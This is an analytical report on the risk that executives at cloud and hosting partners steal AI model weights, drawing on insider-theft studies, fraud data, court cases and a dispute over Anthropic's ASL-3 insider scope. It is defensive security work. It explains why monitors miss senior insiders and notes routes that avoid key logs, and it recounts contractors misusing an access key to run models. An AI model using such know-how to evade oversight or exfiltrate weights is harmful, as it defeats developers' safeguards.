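Twenty-seven of the thieves were "entitled independents", people who act mostly alone and take information to a new job or a side business. They tended to feel that the material was theirs. Three-quarters took it from their own area of work, and 37% had helped to create it. A third had expressed dissatisfaction, typically after the employer refused them a raise, a promotion or a transfer. Over a third had no plan for the information and took it just in case. Fewer than a quarter lied to the employer while taking it, probably because many did not think they were stealing.

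The other 21 cases involved an "ambitious leader", who recruits insiders to steal for a larger purpose, such as founding a competitor. Only a tenth of these cases showed any sign of dissatisfaction. The thieves also planned more carefully, and 71% started at least a month before they left, compared with 33% of the entitled independents. In just over half of the cases, the lead insider had permission to see only part of the material and had to get the rest, mainly by recruiting colleagues.

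Executives can use their rank to get employees to help them steal. The head of public finance at a securities firm had his employees collect documents for a competitor. Over a weekend he sent in a resignation letter for himself and each of them, and the whole group started work at the competitor the following week. An ordinary employee would have had to persuade each colleague to help, and any of them might have reported it.

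Williams fits neither type well. Like an entitled independent, he acted alone and had apparently written some of the code he stole. But he had no known grievance against Trenchant, which promoted him during the period of the thefts, and he negotiated each sale in advance. Even among ambitious leaders, only a tenth sold what they took to a competing organisation.

A cloud company's executive would lack one of the most common motives in this sample. Nearly half of the 48 thieves had helped to create what they stole, and nobody at a cloud company creates a customer's model weights. This is mildly reassuring, but Moore and colleagues warn that their findings do not generalise with any confidence to other cases, and the sample includes only people who were caught. According to an extract from CERT's later book on InformIT, its researchers never found a single pattern for this crime, although they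 did for sabotage.

### Partners' staff in the case files

CERT's *Spotlight On* (Weiland, Moore and colleagues, 2010) found 45 cases among more than 300 in which the insider came from a "trusted business partner", an outside company or person under contract who needs access to the victim's data or systems. Of these insiders, 34 were contractors or temporary staff. Only 11 worked for a company that provided an outsourced service, as a cloud provider's employees do.

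Most of those 11 were clerks. Eight held non-technical jobs, and nearly all of them committed fraud. In a typical case, a claims processor with money troubles invented more than sixty insurance claims and split the payments with her boyfriend and his friends. In the case closest to a theft of model weights, a student was unofficially helping his uncle at a document-copying company. A law firm had hired the company to copy a client's papers, and the student posted the client's trade secrets online. The Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threats Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019) describes what appears to be the same case and puts the loss at about $25 million.

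By 2019, people at partner firms accounted for 20% of the incidents in CERT's data, and in 59% of those incidents the person worked for a company with a contract to serve the victim. Such contractors' employees therefore accounted for about 12% of all incidents, compared with less than 4% in the earlier count. Some of the rise may come from changes in what CERT counted, since the Software Engineering Institute warns that its categories shift over time.

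Neither count records how many of these people were senior. The figures show that theft through a partner is fairly common and that low-paid staff with login credentials commit a good deal of it, but they aren't evidence that executives are honest. A clerk's false claims eventually show up in somebody's accounts, while an executive's theft of information may never appear in any record.

### The critical path

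*Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, a 2015 article by Shaw and Sellers in the CIA's journal, describes betrayal as the end of a long decline. People bring vulnerabilities to the job, such as depression, heavy drinking, a history of breaking rules or friends in a hostile organisation. Strain at home, at work or over money then makes these worse, and the person begins to behave in ways that worry colleagues. The employer either ignores the signs or reacts so clumsily that it makes betrayal more likely. A sensible response can still prevent it.

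The two supporting figures are weak evidence because neither comes with a comparison group. In one study, 20 of 24 convicted American spies had difficulties with alcohol. In another, 92% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work, such as a poor review or a quarrel, before they gave secrets to a foreign government. Most honest employees could probably name a bad experience at work too. Shaw and Sellers also say that only a small minority of people with these vulnerabilities ever do anything hostile.

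In hindsight, Williams fits the path quite well. He reported depression and overwork, and his brother said he took strong medication for a back injury. The company responded very badly, putting him in charge of the inquiry. But it is hard to see what would have alerted anyone in advance. Long hours and constant travel are normal for a general manager, and expensive holidays and a Porsche are unremarkable on a salary of several hundred thousand dollars. According to Zero Day, neither Williams nor the prosecutors identified an event that explained why he started in April 2022.

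The warning signs in this research are mostly behaviour a supervisor would notice, such as lateness, arguments and breaches of security rules. Executives set their own hours, few people can safely complain about their behaviour, and colleagues may take bullying for toughness. So the critical path is likely to miss senior people more often than junior ones, even if they go through the same stages.

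Screening would also flag many innocent people. Suppose a partner firm has 1,000 senior managers, one of whom will steal. A method that identifies nine in ten thieves and wrongly flags one in twenty honest managers would be very good by the standards of this field, but it would flag about 50 honest managers, probably along with the thief. Shaw and Sellers accept that nobody has shown such methods can predict who will act, and they recommend theirs mainly for assessing people who have already attracted concern.

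The last stage of the model, the employer's response, is probably the most helpful in cases involving executives. One company dismissed its chief information officer for using his position to monitor the communications of key executives. Several years later he hacked the company, and after his capture he said he had done it because security staff had humiliated him. A cloud provider that dismisses someone of this rank should assume that the person understands its systems and may be angry.

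### What a well-paid person might want

Highly paid executives may still steal for money, because people measure their income against what they want to spend. Prosecutors said Williams, despite his high pay, wanted "a better lifestyle, bigger home and more jewels".

A larger share of senior thieves may want a position. Of the ambitious leaders in Moore and colleagues' sample, 43% were creating a new business. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about the company's AI computing systems between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. In 2023 he founded a company in China that proposed to train large AI models. Ding was not an executive at Google, but he used its secrets to try to become one elsewhere. If Korean prosecutors are right, Choi Jin-seog did much the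 same on a larger scale, since most of his alleged reward was in shares.

Others steal before they leave for a competitor. Over half of the 48 thieves stole something within a month of resigning. Executives who planned to leave a cloud provider for an AI developer would have to copy the weights while they still had the authority to do so.

Ideological motives are harder to find among executives. The best-known examples in Shaw and Sellers are Ana Montes, an American defence analyst who spied for Cuba, and Chelsea Manning, a soldier who gave classified files to WikiLeaks in 2010. A partner's executive might believe that everyone should have access to powerful models, or that their own country should. Such an executive would not need a buyer, because they could publish the weights, and they might not worry much about losing their salary.

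There is more evidence about recruitment by a foreign state or company. *Spotlight On* (Collins, Spooner et al., 2013) covers 29 thefts from American organisations for the benefit of someone abroad. In 18 of them the foreign organisation took part or at least knew, and in six of those it made the first approach and supplied money or technical help. In the other 11 thefts, the thief made the offer. In ten of the 29 thefts, the thief had "senior" or "manager" in their job title, but that count includes non-executives such as senior research engineers.

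The beneficiary was in the thief's country of birth in 22 of the 29 cases. This is a poor basis for suspecting foreign-born staff. The sample contains only thefts for foreign beneficiaries, so people with ties abroad were bound to be common in it, and it leaves out the far larger number of foreign-born employees who never stole anything.

Recruiters often begin gently. A foreign third party invited one senior research engineer to lecture in the country where he was born, and during the trip a company there offered him consulting work. Over more than five years, the company paid him over $150,000 for his employer's secrets. Moore and colleagues point out that a recruit who has helped once can be blackmailed, so someone who started for money may later be coerced into continuing. Shaw and Sellers suggest that intelligence officers could use the critical path to judge who is susceptible to recruitment.

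A state may also have intermediaries inside the victim's country. In October 2026 an American court sentenced Liren Lai and Yuance Chen to 30 months in prison each for working for China's Ministry of State Security. IANS's *Two Chinese agents jailed in US military case* (2026) reports that they helped efforts to recruit sources in the US military and arranged for someone to leave a backpack with about $10,000 in a locker. That sum is unlikely to tempt a vice-president, but a state that wanted a model badly enough could offer far more, or threaten relatives and property within its reach.

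### Deterrence as a sum

Economists treat deterrence as a comparison between what a crime pays and what it is likely to cost, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty. Let *G* be the gain from a theft, *L* what the thief loses on top of the gain if caught, and *p* the chance of being caught. A thief who cares only about money comes out ahead when

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*,

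which is the same as *p* < *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

Williams's contracts promised him about $4 million. He earned $775,000 in 2024, so an 87-month sentence costs him about $5.6 million in pay, and he also loses the gain from the thefts. In money terms, the thefts were worth committing if he thought the chance of capture was below 4 ÷ (4 + 5.6), or about 42%.

The table holds the sentence at 87 months and varies the thief's pay and the price. The last two columns show the chance of capture below which the theft is profitable.

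| Yearly pay | Pay lost over 87 months | Theft worth $4 million | Theft worth $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $1.1 million | 79% | 98% |
| $775,000 | $5.6 million | 42% | 90% |
| $3 million | $21.8 million | 16% | 70% |
| $10 million | $72.5 million | 5% | 41% |

High pay deters theft in this calculation. An offer that would tempt a technician even with a 75% chance of prison pays off for a vice-president on $3 million a year only if that chance is below one in six. But a model could sell for much more than eight hacking tools. Training a leading model cost more than $50 million in 2023, so a buyer who paid $50 million for a stolen one might still save money. At that price, even an executive on $10 million a year gains if the chance of capture is 41% or lower.

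The calculation leaves out much that should have deterred Williams. He received only about $1.3 million of the $4 million, and for that amount the thefts were worthwhile only if the chance of being caught was below 19%. The court also ordered him to pay his employer $10 million beyond what he had already agreed to return. If he can ever pay it, the break-even chance for the full $4 million falls to about 20%. Nobody will offer him a comparable job after prison. His wife and children have lost their home and moved back to Australia, and according to his lawyer, quoted in Zero Day, friends abandoned him and colleagues shunned him. Most executives would presumably refuse to steal at any price because they think it is wrong.

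Other factors missing from the calculation make theft more attractive. The thief gets the money immediately, while punishment comes years later, if at all. The calculation also leaves out what theft is worth to someone who wants to found a company or serve a country.

An executive who steals a model gains *G* if undetected and loses *L* if caught, which happens with probability *p*. If a state threatens them with harm worth *R* for refusing, theft is the better choice for them whenever *p* < (*G* + *R*) ÷ (*G* + *L*). When *R* is greater than *L*, this holds even if capture is certain, so the penalty cannot deter them. A coerced executive needs a safe way to report the threat, and the prospect of a longer sentence might make them less likely to come forward.

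### Certainty and severity

A 50% chance of two years in prison seems to deter people more than a 5% chance of twenty years, though both come to one expected year. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which draws on a review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". It adds that even draconian punishment has little effect if criminals think they are unlikely to be caught. Nagin reached the same view in a later review, quoted in the Death Penalty Information Center's *Deterrence Is Based on Certainty of Apprehension, Not Severity of Punishment*.

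This research mostly concerns ordinary crime, and nobody has run a comparable test on executives. The entitled independents in CERT's sample showed little concern about being caught, which Moore and colleagues link to a tendency to overestimate their own abilities and underestimate other people's. Successful executives may well share that tendency, so they might not weigh long sentences more carefully than burglars do, even though they are educated and have a lot to lose.

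Deterrence depends on how likely a thief thinks they are to be caught. Williams had good reason to think the chance was low once he was overseeing the inquiry. His earlier sales probably weakened the deterrent as well. He already risked prison for selling seven items when he agreed to sell the eighth for $500,000, so he had less to lose than someone considering a first theft.

An AI developer can easily make a partner's senior staff think they are more likely to be caught by telling them that the developer itself logs every decryption. This works only if they believe it, and it does nothing about copies that never pass through the developer's key service.

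In *Perceptual Deterrence*, the social psychologist Tyler (2024) agrees that perceived certainty matters most, but calls deterrence "a costly mechanism to achieve minor gains in compliance" and thinks other approaches are at least as powerful. This is a reason for a partner firm to remove the executive's access to the weights before spending heavily on threats of punishment.

### What the law allows and what courts impose

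Williams faced up to ten years in prison per count for theft of trade secrets. Economic espionage carries a maximum of 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine per count, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies* (2026).

These maximums are a bad guide to actual outcomes. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of each offence, which carried a combined maximum of 175 years. The judge then set aside the espionage convictions but left the seven for stealing trade secrets in place. Although Ding had applied to a government-sponsored talent programme, the judge found that the evidence did not establish that he knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit during the relevant period.

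On 1 September 2026 the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and almost $190,000 in restitution. The judge also imposed a trivial fine, which *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives as $2,500 and *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives as $25,000.

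If Williams had expected Ding's sentence, he would have expected to lose about $770,000 in pay, and his thefts would have been profitable at any chance of capture below 84%. The two cases differ, since Williams sold his employer's products to a broker that openly supplied the Russian state. But an executive who reads about both will learn that stealing technology can bring a sentence of anywhere from less than one year to more than seven.

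Other sentences have been lighter still. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case* reports that an American court sentenced a man in Arizona to time served for conspiring to steal chip design data. The research engineer who sold secrets for five years got probation and home detention, although Collins and colleagues put the value of those secrets at more than $45 million. The company that paid him was fined over $4 million. South Korean courts have recently been tougher, sentencing Jeon to five years and Kim to more than six.

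A prosecutor seeking the heavier charge against someone who sold model weights would face the same problem as in Ding's case. The seller might deal with a private company, and it would be hard to prove what the seller knew about its government's interest.

### Buyers and thieves abroad

A penalty deters only people whom a court can reach. Collins and colleagues note that the police may be unable to find an insider who has left the United States, and that even after an arrest, another country must agree to extradition. A foreign company that receives the secret is also less obliged to return it than an American one.

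The possibility that a thief is out of reach lowers *p*, which is the chance that the thief is both discovered and still within reach. If each is 50%, *p* is 25%, well below the 42% at which Williams's thefts stopped paying. Cloud companies run data centres in dozens of countries, and some of the managers with authority over them already live outside the developer's home jurisdiction. A developer can choose where its partners may keep weights, and the local courts' record in such cases is a good reason to prefer one country over another.

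The distance also puts the seller at a disadvantage. Williams could hardly sue a Russian broker for the unpaid part of his $4 million, and a buyer who has received a complete model has little reason to pay the last instalment. A careful thief would therefore demand full payment in advance, which a careful buyer would refuse.

### Why a victim may say nothing

Prosecutors announced the charges against Williams without naming Trenchant or the Russian buyer. Reporters identified Trenchant because TechCrunch had published the dismissed developer's story two days earlier. Zero Day reported that the court later agreed to close the planned restitution hearing to the public so that Trenchant and intelligence officials could speak freely about the stolen tools and the damage.

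Trenchant had the FBI involved from the start, but a cloud provider that discovered a theft by one of its own vice-presidents would have strong commercial reasons to keep it private. Other customers would ask what else the person had copied, the developer would probably sue, and a trial might expose how the provider's security works. The developer might want silence too, especially if it was raising money or had promised a government that its weights were safe. The easiest solution for both companies would be a resignation with a confidentiality agreement, which would leave the thief free to work somewhere else.

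Keeping thefts quiet weakens deterrence, since executives who never hear of a colleague going to prison will assume that the chance is low. It also distorts the research, because CERT finds its cases through court records and the press. Its figures therefore omit thefts that were settled privately, and senior people are probably best able to negotiate such settlements. A contract that requires the partner to report any suspected theft to the developer, and lets the developer go to the police, would remove some of the temptation.

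### Who vets a supplier's executives

In most cases, only the supplier vets its senior executives. The board chooses the chief executive, who chooses the other senior managers, and the checks on them mostly look for incompetence and anything that could embarrass the company. Governments vet some executives. An American company that does classified work must have its most senior manager cleared, but the clearance is meant to protect the government's secrets, and an executive who has no part in that work may never go through the clearance process.

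Customers usually check the partner company but not its people. According to a CERT presentation on good practice, some organisations write security controls into their partners' contracts, hold partners to the same controls as their own staff and audit the partners' policies. These measures are useful against a careless supplier, but they don't show whether the person who signs the policies has large debts or a stake in a rival.

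Gekker and colleagues list personnel vetting for access to sensitive AI among their priorities, but not in their top ten. Their top priority is a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Such a strategy would put pressure on the most dangerous buyers, but it would do little about an executive who sold to a private company.

A developer could ask its partner to name the few executives who can approve exceptions for the systems that hold its weights, and to have them declare their debts, outside businesses and foreign commitments every year. Amazon or Google would probably refuse to show a customer its vice-presidents' finances, especially a customer it partly owns. A small hosting firm that needed the business might agree, and the check would be most useful there because a founder may be able to reach the weights personally.

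Even so, vetting will probably help only modestly, as Williams's background suggests, and people's circumstances change after they are hired. Telling the developer when executives leave might achieve more for less effort, since many thieves act within a month of resigning. The Software Engineering Institute describes a contractor that dismissed a systems administrator on a Friday and did not tell the government agency whose computers he looked after. His remote access still worked, and over the weekend he shut down the agency's server. A partner could easily promise to tell the developer the same day if any executive with authority over the developer's weights resigns or is dismissed.

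## How senior insiders are detected and why it takes long

Punishment deters mainly through the chance of being caught, which nobody has measured for executives who steal technology. Fraud examiners have measured something similar, how long people of different ranks steal from an employer before anyone notices. Executives go unnoticed almost three times as long as ordinary staff.

### Rank and discovery in fraud cases

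Every two years the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members about frauds people committed against their own employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries, which members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

| Rank of the culprit | Share of cases | Median loss | Median time to discovery | Loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
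| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months | $6,300 |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months | $8,900 |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months | $20,700 |

Executives' frauds last longer partly because executives more often commit the kinds of fraud that run for a long time. Twenty per cent of the cases in upper management involved false accounts, compared with 6% of all cases, and that kind of fraud ran for a median of 24 months whoever committed it. Upper management also committed expenses fraud, which ran for 18 months, more than twice as often as the average culprit.

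Frauds are most often discovered because somebody speaks up. Across all ranks, tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15% and management reviews 13%. No other method, including automated monitoring, exposed more than about 5%. Employees gave 55% of the tips, and customers and vendors gave most of the rest.

When monitoring software did catch a fraud, the scheme had run for a median of seven months, compared with 12 months for frauds exposed by a tip and 24 for those the employer learned of from the police. Peter Williams, whose case belongs in the last group, had been selling Trenchant's code for 30 months when the FBI warned the company.

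The median fraud took 12 months to detect whether one person, two people or a larger group took part, although the larger groups stole about six times as much as a lone culprit. The participants in these group frauds were accomplices with something to lose. An executive who uses subordinates creates witnesses, and a subordinate who has innocently followed an odd order may be more willing to talk than an accomplice.

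Trade secret lawsuits give a rough idea of who takes technology. In 2010, the American lawyer David Almeling and colleagues counted federal court decisions and found that in more than 85% of cases the accused was an employee or business partner of the secret's owner. In the latest year they counted, employees outnumbered partners by about two to one. These shares probably overstate the role of insiders, because owners can sue only people they have identified, and they seldom identify foreign hackers. The count also does not separate executives from everyone else. But partners were accused often enough that a developer who watches only its own staff leaves out a large group.

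### How far the fraud figures carry over

Unlike most fraud, copying a model's weights leaves no discrepancy in the accounts for a careful bookkeeper to find. Few of the ACFE cases resemble this kind of theft. Only 15 of the culprits worked in research and development, and 74 in information technology.

Early detection may also limit the loss less in model theft than in fraud. Most frauds in the sample were a series of small thefts, each of which gave someone another chance to notice, while a thief needs to copy a model only once. Catching an executive's fraud a year earlier saves the employer about $250,000 at the median rate, but catching a weight thief a year earlier may save the developer nothing, because the buyer already has the copy. Early detection still helps if the thief has not yet found a buyer or plans to steal the next model.

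The sample also leaves out undiscovered frauds. If executives hide their thefts better than clerks do, the real difference between the ranks is larger than 23 months against eight. The top category includes owners of small businesses, who have nobody above them, so the 23-month figure is a better guide to the founder of a small hosting firm than to a vice-president at Amazon.

I would expect the order of the ranks to carry over to stolen technology, but not the number of months.

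### Why rank delays discovery

Monitoring software generally learns what is normal for a person or a job and flags departures from it. This works fairly well for a storage administrator, because the job is narrow. An executive asks about projects across the company and deals with emergencies, so very little counts as a departure. If the executive acts through subordinates, the logs may show only an authorised engineer doing authorised work.

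Camera footage has the same weakness. In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), the complaint cites footage of him near the room on several dates, which looked suspicious because he was not authorized to enter. Similar footage of a vice-president would have looked like someone going to a meeting.

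Subordinates are also slow to report a boss. Whistleblowers in the ACFE sample most often told their direct supervisor (32% of cases), which warns the thief if the supervisor is the one stealing. Intimidation probably adds to the delay, since frauds by people who bullied colleagues, refused to share duties or never took a holiday had median durations of 18 to 24 months. A subordinate may also have seen only one ordinary-looking request, which is weak evidence for accusing someone who decides promotions.

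Executives do not seem to override controls more often than other people. The examiners blamed an override for about a fifth of cases at every rank. Executives' frauds differed in that the examiners also blamed a fifth of them on a poor tone, meaning that the leaders themselves set a bad example. Staff who see their managers ignore small rules every week have less reason to notice a serious breach.

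Training may encourage staff to report, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. In the ACFE's sample, 71% of the employees who gave tips had received fraud training, from which the ACFE concludes that trained employees were more than twice as likely to give a useful tip. But 67% of the organisations in the sample trained their employees, so trained people would have given about two-thirds of the tips even if training had no effect.

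Reports of fraud tend to go to management. Victims told their managers in 64% of cases, but their boards in only 25% and the police in 27%. This is sensible if the thief is a clerk, but a suspected executive may end up controlling the inquiry, as happened at Trenchant.

### What an alarm is worth

Monitoring a large number of people has the same drawback as screening them, since most of the alarms are false. Suppose that one person among *N* people with access to a model's weights is a thief. The monitor flags a thief 90% of the time, and it wrongly flags 1% of honest people. The chance that any one alarm is right is then

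0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.01 × (*N* − 1)).

The top of the fraction is the expected number of thieves flagged, and the bottom is the expected number of people flagged altogether.

| People with access | Honest people flagged | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 30 | 3% |
| 500 | 5 | 15% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 65% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 91% |

If 3,000 people are monitored, investigators will find an innocent explanation for 97 out of 100 alarms. After a few months, they would start to assume that the next person is innocent too, especially if that person is a vice-president who is annoyed at being questioned. With 50 people, an alarm is more likely to be right than wrong, so it is worth upsetting someone senior to investigate it.

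Firms should limit access before buying a better monitor. Among 3,000 people, a monitor that never missed a thief but still wrongly flagged 1% of honest people would raise the chance that a flagged person is a thief only from 2.9% to 3.2%. Keeping the original detection rate but cutting false alarms to 0.1% of honest people would raise it to 23%. Decoy files are useful because honest people have no need to open them, so an alarm from one is rarely a mistake.

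The improvement from 3% to 65% depends on the thief still being among the 50. If a partner firm removed 2,950 people at random, it would almost certainly remove the thief too. An alarm would then be no more reliable than before, but the firm would still be better off, because there would usually be no thief to find and hardly any false alarms to investigate.

A senior thief is less likely to lose access when a partner shortens its access list, because senior people decide who stays on it. Executives also tend to keep permissions they no longer use, since nobody wants to take them away. A developer that asks a partner to shorten its list should therefore ask for a reason for every name, including the most senior. There is disagreement about how many people at a large cloud company can reach a customer's weights.

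The example also overstates how well the monitor would detect thieves among executives. It assumes a 90% detection rate for everyone, but a monitor that relies on departures from normal behaviour will do worse with executives. If it caught a thief among the 50 executives only 30% of the time, most alarms about executives would still be false. Monitoring a short list of people doesn't solve this, so the developer needs evidence that does not depend on what the partner considers normal.

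### Outside inquiries and the owner's own logs

The developer's own log of decryptions can help detect a senior insider if someone compares it with the partner's records. A key sent to a machine the partner never listed, or on a day when nobody had ordered new capacity, would need an explanation no matter who approved it.

Two independent records also reduce false alarms. Suppose the developer's check is as accurate as the partner's monitor, and the two companies open an inquiry only when both raise an alarm about the same person. Among 3,000 people, the chance that the alarm is right rises from 3% to

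0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 0.0001 × 2,999),

or about 73%. The price is that the pair catches 81% of thieves instead of 90%. The calculation works only if the two checks make mistakes for different reasons. If a routine delivery of a new model sets off both, they are really one check. Nor would a key log help against somebody who read the weights from a running server's memory.

Developers and partners should keep these logs for years. Ding began copying Google's files 19 months before the company noticed, and Williams confessed 40 months after he first wrote to the broker. If Google had deleted its logs after a year, it would have lost its records of about the first seven months of Ding's copying.

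At the partner firm, investigators outside the suspect's chain of command would usually report to independent board members. An outside law firm is a weaker safeguard if the executive's own department hires it and writes its instructions. The contract could name the investigator in advance and require that any suspicion be reported to the developer and the partner's management on the same day, so that the suspect could not delay the news.

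The partner's staff also need a way to reach the developer directly. In the ACFE sample, frauds lasted a median of 12 months at organisations with a hotline and 17 months at those without one. Among the victim organisations, 24% of those with fewer than 100 employees had a hotline, compared with 85% of larger ones, so a small hosting firm is less likely to have one. A developer could open its own hotline to the employees of all its partners.

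Some cheaper measures are associated with even larger differences. Frauds lasted eight months at employers that carried out surprise audits and 16 months at those that did not. They lasted eight months at employers with compulsory holidays or job rotation, compared with 12 months at those without. A holiday helps because someone else has to do the absent person's work, and a deputy might ask why an old exception to the security rules is still open. However, executives are the employees most able to refuse a holiday. Companies that carry out surprise audits are also probably better run in other ways, so the audits explain only part of the difference.

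### Cases at AI companies

So far, no one accused of taking secrets from a leading AI company has been an executive of a partner firm. The accused were engineers employed by the AI companies themselves, which made them easier to catch than a partner's vice-president would be. The table compares their cases with one in which the culprits worked for suppliers.

| Case | What raised the alarm | From first known act to discovery | Stage |
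|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Google noticed a later upload | About 19 months | Convicted of stealing trade secrets, appealing |
| Xuechen Li, xAI | xAI's review of its security logs, by its own account | Under three weeks | Civil suit filed in August 2025 |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Staff found a recorder behind a television | About two days | Charged in October 2026 |
| Contractors at Anthropic's vendors | A tip from outside | Access lasted several weeks | Anthropic confirmed the misuse |

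Google's network had recorded Ding's uploads since May 2022, but nobody stopped him. According to the indictment, Google noticed in December 2023 that he was uploading more files to a personal account while he was in China. He told the company's investigator that the files were a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them. Google cut off his access and searched his past network activity only after it learned, about three weeks later, that he had presented himself at an investors' conference in Beijing as the head of his own company. The search revealed the earlier copying. Prosecutors also said that another employee had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work.

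Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of theft and said he had been secretly working for two companies in China, according to their announcement, *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge who later threw out Ding's espionage convictions as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". If the judge is right, it is worrying that Google, one of the world's most capable technology companies, took 19 months to notice. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

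Ding gave himself away partly by telling investors about his company. A cloud executive who handed a model to a single buyer would not have to advertise the way a thief founding a business does.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. Its complaint alleges that he copied confidential files to his own storage in July, shortly before resigning to join OpenAI, and that he tried to hide this. xAI says that it found the copying in a routine review of its security logs, and that Li admitted taking files when its lawyers met him. A court has not tested this account here as a jury tested the one about Ding. If it is right, xAI needed under three weeks, probably because it had software that looked for exactly this and because people who resign attract attention. Someone who copied files and stayed in the job would be harder to pick out.

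At OpenAI, staff found the recorder on 30 September 2026, plugged into the back of a television and hidden in toilet paper. They concluded somebody had installed it about two days earlier. On 5 October, according to the complaint, Alfozan entered the room and seemed to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened an unattended bag in another room and found a similar recorder with his wallet and identity card.

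Constantin (2026) reports in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* that OpenAI used its own models to study the device and identify who had planted it. The company says nobody took model weights, source code or customer data. Agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Saudi Arabia, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. He is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. He is presumed innocent, and his lawyers have asked the public to withhold judgment.

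Some of the evidence existed before anyone found the recorder. The complaint says that Alfozan had used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and the locations of "leadership and exec" staff (Kanchwala, 2026, *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*). Anyone trying to arrange a meeting might have asked any one of these questions. They look damning only together and in hindsight, as is usual with early warning signs.

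In November, prosecutors added that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026). If the prosecutors are right, the clumsy device led investigators to copying that might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

The alleged link with Saudi Arabia is also unproven. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that in October prosecutors did not accuse any government of directing him, though they cited his frequent contact with a member of the royal family when they opposed bail. A court later freed him on a $1 million bond. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that prosecutors asked on 25 November to return him to custody, arguing that his communications with Saudi officials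 gave him a reason to flee.

DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers responded to the case by calling for tighter limits on employees' access. Those limits would help with engineers, but would have made no difference to anyone entitled to be in the room.

### Discovery across a company boundary

In April 2026 Anthropic received an outside tip about the vendors that label its training data. It confirmed that a few contractors there had exploited a flaw to get an access key and used it to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws this from the risk report Anthropic published in August, and adds that the route stayed open for several weeks. The key let the contractors send requests and read answers,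 but they did not access the weights.

Anthropic's own monitoring apparently did not raise the alarm, possibly in part because the company was not watching the platforms on which contractors rate its models. Its February risk report did not treat them as a source of risk. To its credit, Anthropic has since published a correction, raising its estimate of the overall risk in February from very low to low. But a developer that overlooks contractors who use its models every day could easily overlook the executives of a hosting company, whom it never meets.

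Reporters that month described what may be the same incident or a separate one. Members of a private online forum reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and backed up their account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where to find the model partly from information hackers had stolen from Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data, so a leak at one supplier seems to have helped people misuse access at another. The group still had access when the press reported the incident about two weeks later.

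In both accounts the developer learned of the problem because somebody talked. The forum's members were apparently curious people who wanted to show off what they had done. An executive who copied weights for a foreign government or for the partner's own laboratory would tell as few people as possible. The partner might not tell the developer either. In the ACFE sample, 35% of the organisations that did not call the police gave fear of bad publicity as a reason.

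Anthropic could at least check the requests that the contractors sent. Copying a model would leave traces only in the partner's records and in any log the developer kept itself, so a developer has to set up that log before it has a reason to look.

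## The dispute over whether partner executives count as insiders

A developer's obligation to protect its models from executives at the companies that host them depends partly on what it has promised. In 2025 Anthropic published a list of the attackers it aimed to keep away from its weights. That November, Oliver Habryka argued that the list covered espionage teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that Anthropic was probably breaking its promise. Two Anthropic employees disagreed, and much of the argument was about what "insider" and "access" meant.

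### The ASL-3 Security Standard

Anthropic's policy, first published in September 2023, requires stronger protection for more dangerous models. A model needed the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

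To meet the standard in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic listed these attackers, and changed part of the list on 14 May 2025, when this version took effect.

| Attacker | Before 14 May 2025 | From 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and terrorist organisations | In scope | In scope |
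| Corporate espionage teams | In scope | In scope |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted methods | In scope | In scope |
| State programmes that target Anthropic specifically | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can develop new zero-day attacks | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Insiders without access to systems that process weights | In scope | In scope |
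| Insiders with access to those systems | In scope | Out of scope |
| Insiders working for a state | Out of scope only if highly sophisticated | Out of scope |

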